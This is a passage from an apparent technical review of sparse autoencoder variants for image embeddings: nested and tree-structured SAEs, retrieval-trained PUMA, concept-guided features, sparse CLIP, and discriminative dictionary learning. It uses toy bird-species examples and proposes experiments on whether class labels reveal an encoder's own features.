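Nested SAEs are also called Matryoshka SAEs, after the Russian dolls. Grandien and colleagues distinguish those that nest the limits on active features from those that nest dictionaries.

Zaigrajew and colleagues nest the limits. Their encoder scores all the features once. They then keep the 2 largest values, the 4 largest, the 8 largest and so on, and the same decoder reconstructs the embedding from each selection. Training minimises the weighted sum of the errors:

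$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \alpha_i\,\|x - \hat{x}_i\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_i$ is the reconstruction at the $i$-th of $h$ limits. The weights $\alpha_i$ are either all equal or higher for the shorter codes.

For the toy Hairy Woodpecker, whose coefficients are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.4, limits of 1, 2 and 4 active features give errors of 1.16, 0.16 and 0. Without a beak feature, the last error would rise to 0.16. The beak feature would not reduce the error of an ordinary SAE with $k = 2$ on this image, but it does reduce the nested SAE's error at the longest limit. With equal weights on the three errors, losing the beak feature raises the total from 1.32 to 1.48, or 12%. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, it raises the total from 3.80 to 3.96, or 4%. Giving short codes more weight therefore makes the weakest features matter less to the total error.

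The nested SAEs had low errors and almost no dead features, but their codes were long, meaning that many features were active. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that about 80% of the entries are zero, which leaves over 1,000 of the 6,144 features active, more than the 768 numbers in the embedding. The version that emphasises short codes agreed with the original predictions no more often than TopK with $k = 256$, which had fewer active features.

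The nested design does let one SAE work at many code lengths. When the researchers kept only the largest features, TopK trained with $k = 32$ was slightly better for very short codes, but it soon stopped improving as they kept more features, while the nested SAE continued to improve. A researcher could use a nested SAE to find the code length at which a probe first separates two woodpeckers.

Bussmann and colleagues nest the dictionary instead, which discourages absorption because the first group of features has to reconstruct the input without the later ones. Suppose the first group contains a "gull" feature but no species features. If "gull" is active on a Herring Gull, the group misses only the species mark, and the error is 0.5. If a later "Herring Gull" feature has absorbed "gull", the group misses the gull part too, and the error is 25.5. According to the summary in *Tree SAE*, absorption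 affected a plain SAE on Bussmann and colleagues' toy data, while the nested SAE learned both general and specific features correctly.

However, preventing absorption could make fine distinctions easier to lose, because it favours a general feature plus separate features for small marks, which TopK drops first. In the gull example, nested limits instead favour whole-species features, because one such feature reconstructs a gull completely at a limit of 1. Real SAEs don't follow this example so neatly.

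### Tree-structured SAEs

*Tree SAE* gives each feature in a lower layer a more general parent in a layer above it, and sets the feature's value to zero whenever the parent is inactive. A "Herring mark" feature under "gull" could therefore be active only when "gull" is active. The training loss sums the reconstruction errors from the first layer alone, the first two layers together, and so on, which makes the parents useful without their children.

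The activation rule alone doesn't guarantee a sensible tree. In one trained model, a parent for expressions of time had a child that was active on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The parent was weakly active on those words too. The paper therefore also requires the decoder directions of parent and child to align with the child's concept, as found by a linear probe. In photographs, a woodpecker mark under "tree trunk" could satisfy the activation rule but fail this second requirement.

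During training, the method moves dead children to other parents. Parents with more accumulated error get more children, divided to make the smallest error per child as large as possible. If flowers had an accumulated error of 900 and gulls 100, nine of ten children would go to flowers and one to gulls, and that one child couldn't represent four separate species marks. A parent's mistakes also affect its children, so if "gull" misses a distant bird, the method loses all of the bird's species marks.

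In experiments on the language model GPT-2, tree SAEs had less splitting and absorption than TopK SAEs and about as much as nested SAEs. They reconstructed better than either but had many dead features, which the paper attributes to the rigid tree. Less splitting would make the dictionary tidier but could remove whole-species features that make gulls easy to tell apart.

### Training on matching items

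Retrieval training makes a difference more valuable if it helps to find the right item. Attimonelli, De Bellis and colleagues (2026), in *PUMA*, turned embeddings of images and text into sparse codes for search. The original model stays fixed. The SAE first learns to reconstruct its embeddings and preserve their similarities, while a small contrastive loss already rewards the right matches. A final stage concentrates on that loss:

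$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}} = -\log \frac{\exp(z_q^\top z_+/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_q^\top z_j/\tau)}$$

where $z_q$ is the code of the query, $z_+$ the code of the right match and $z_j$ the codes of all candidates in the batch. Here $\tau$ scales the similarities. The loss falls when the right match becomes more similar to the query than the other candidates are, so even a small mark can matter if the wrong candidates lack it.

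Those candidates have to include lookalikes. In a batch of 256 photographs drawn evenly from 10,000 species, a photograph of a Hairy Woodpecker would appear alongside one of a Downy Woodpecker only about 2.5% of the time. PUMA adds difficult wrong answers where the dataset provides them.

Of its tests, clothing search is the closest to fine-grained classification. In Fashion200K, the model has to find a garment among 201,824 images from a description. FashionIQ queries combine an image of clothes with a requested change, and CIRR queries do the same with everyday scenes. The scores below are nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant images come earlier in the top ten and has a maximum of 1.

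| Representation | Fashion200K | FashionIQ | CIRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 0.079 | 0.171 | 0.424 |
| Dense autoencoder with the same retrieval losses | 0.106 | 0.133 | 0.389 |
| Sparse encoder without a decoder | 0.097 | 0.137 | 0.363 |
| PUMA | 0.114 | 0.168 | 0.436 |

On Fashion200K, the dense autoencoder achieved about three quarters of PUMA's gain, so most of that gain seems to come from training on clothing searches rather than from sparsity. Sparsity helped more clearly on the other two datasets, where the dense autoencoder did much worse than the original embedding. The reconstruction loss also seems to help, because the sparse encoder without a decoder did worse than PUMA on all three datasets.

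PUMA's codes are unlikely to work as lists of nameable features. Its dictionaries have at least 32,768 features, but at most 497 were ever active in the settings Attimonelli and colleagues examined. In one setting, only 199 features were in use, and nearly 160 were active on each item. The average feature was therefore active on roughly four in five items, so knowing that one is active does little to distinguish one item from another.

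### Giving the SAE a list of concepts

Kulkarni and colleagues let the user choose some of the features. They score every SAE feature on how well it matches a concept and how strongly it steers the output of a second model, such as one that describes images. They keep about 30,000 of the best features, delete the rest, and add a new feature for each requested concept that the remaining ones don't cover. They train the new features to reconstruct what the deleted ones represented and to follow CLIP's zero-shot scores for their concepts. Another loss makes a concept recoverable from the reconstruction. Only the five strongest concept features contribute to each reconstruction.

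The average match between features and concepts rose from 0.154 to 0.244 on CLIP-Dissect's scale. Deleting weak features explains most of the increase, because the retained features already averaged 0.238. The added features averaged 0.323, but this may be inflated because they had learned from a CLIP model and a larger CLIP model scored them.

For woodpeckers, a user could request "long beak" and "short beak". But the training targets come from CLIP's text vectors, which can fail to separate the classes even when the image embeddings do. If CLIP gave both woodpeckers similar scores for "long beak", the new feature would learn not to separate them.

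### Training CLIP to be sparse

Qin and colleagues trained CLIP to produce sparse outputs without an SAE. They widened its final projection from 768 to 55,296 entries and added a ReLU, but kept the usual loss for matching images and captions. In small trials, both changes were necessary. Adding the ReLU alone lowered accuracy, and widening the projection alone didn't raise it. They could control sparsity by limiting how sharply the loss separates similar and dissimilar pairs. The table shows zero-shot accuracy for the full-size models.

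| Model | Active entries | ImageNet | Stanford Cars | FGVC-Aircraft | Oxford Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense CLIP | All | 78.0% | 92.0% | 50.8% | 93.1% |
| Sparse CLIP | 0.66% | 77.1% | 92.0% | 53.7% | 93.1% |
| Sparser version | 0.47% | 77.0% | 91.8% | 48.5% | 92.9% |

Accuracy on cars and pets hardly changed. On aircraft, one sparse model did better than dense CLIP and the other did worse, so the effect of sparsity is unclear. These are still the best results on similar classes for any method in this section, since the codes are very sparse and the classifier uses them directly.

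Sparse CLIP required training on 2.2 billion image-text pairs, and its wider projection made the image encoder 14% larger. Qin and colleagues can't rule out that the extra parameters, rather than sparsity, caused the gains. They also caution that findings about sparse CLIP don't transfer directly to existing dense models. Finding out what an existing encoder represents would therefore still require an SAE or a probe.

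### The older idea of a class term

Class labels are the most direct way to specify which differences a dictionary should keep. Computer vision researchers tried using them long before anyone trained SAEs on transformers. In 1996, Olshausen and Field showed that a sparse code trained on natural images learns small, oriented edge patterns. In 2006, the K-SVD algorithm made dictionaries easier to train on image patches, but it still optimised only reconstruction.

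Mairal, Bach and colleagues added a discriminative term in *Discriminative Learned Dictionaries for Local Image Analysis* (2008). They trained a separate dictionary for each class to reconstruct that class well and the others badly, and used the dictionaries to label regions by texture and to locate objects. Zhang and Li's *Discriminative K-SVD* (2010), which they tested on faces, instead used one dictionary and trained a linear classifier with it. In simplified form, the loss is

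$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1 + \gamma\,\|y - Wz\|_2^2$$

where $D$ is the dictionary, $y$ the label, $W$ the classifier's weights and $\gamma$ the importance of classification. A year later, Jiang, Lin and Davis added a term that encourages images of the same class to use the same dictionary entries, and tested it on objects as well as faces.

The class term can make it better to keep the beak feature, with a coefficient of 0.5, than the background feature, with a coefficient of 0.6. Keeping the beak instead raises the reconstruction error by 0.11, but if the two species have labels 0 and 1, it lowers the average squared classification error from 0.25 to about 0.03. Keeping the beak is therefore better when $\gamma$ is above about 0.5.

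When classifying a new photograph, the early methods didn't have its label, so they chose the code by reconstruction and sparsity alone and could again select the background feature. *Task-Driven Dictionary Learning* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2012) addressed this by training the dictionary on the classification errors of codes computed without labels. An SAE's encoder never receives the label either, so a class term could train it in a similar way.

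### Does a class term reveal the encoder's features or the labels?

A class term in the training loss may preserve the difference between two woodpecker species and still give a misleading picture of the encoder. Any feature that predicts the label can lower this term, and a tree-trunk feature may be easier to learn than a beak feature. If the labels are species, separating males from females doesn't lower the term, even though DINO or CLIP may represent plumage clearly.

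Captions can have a similar effect. One of sparse CLIP's features responded early in training to red fruits and various creatures, later to rose hips, and finally to dog roses, with rose hips still among the images that activated it most strongly. The flower and the fruit look very different, so captions that name the plant probably brought them together. The feature matches the species reasonably well, but it would poorly describe what the images have in common visually.

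A class term can't create information, so if the code separates new photographs of the two species, the embedding must already contain a difference between them. A reconstruction loss favours whatever has high variance, so the class term can be seen as correcting a bias against small marks.

I think the reply is right about information but doesn't settle whether the encoder uses the difference.

 The class term could make prominent a faint direction that the encoder's later layers and classifier ignore.

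Testing on held-out species would help settle part of the dispute. A researcher could train two SAEs on the same photographs, one with species labels for half of the bird genera and one without labels, and then measure how much of the original d′ each preserves. Suppose the SAE trained without labels preserves 50% for every pair of species. If the other SAE preserves 90% in the labelled genera and 50% in the rest, it has learned only the distinctions in its label list. If it instead preserves 80% in the rest, it has learned from the labels to keep small marks that birds have in general.

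Repeating the training with shuffled labels would reveal overfitting, and testing on new photographs of woodpeckers on feeders would show whether a feature responds to tree trunks rather than to the birds. Training a dense autoencoder, like the one in the PUMA experiments, with the same labels would separate the effect of the labels from that of sparsity.

To test whether the encoder uses the feature, the researcher could edit it as in the bird experiment, with realistic values and a classifier trained without the SAE. If lowering "long beak" moves the prediction from Hairy towards Downy more than equally large edits to other active features do, the encoder and its classifier relied on that direction before the class term made it easy to find.
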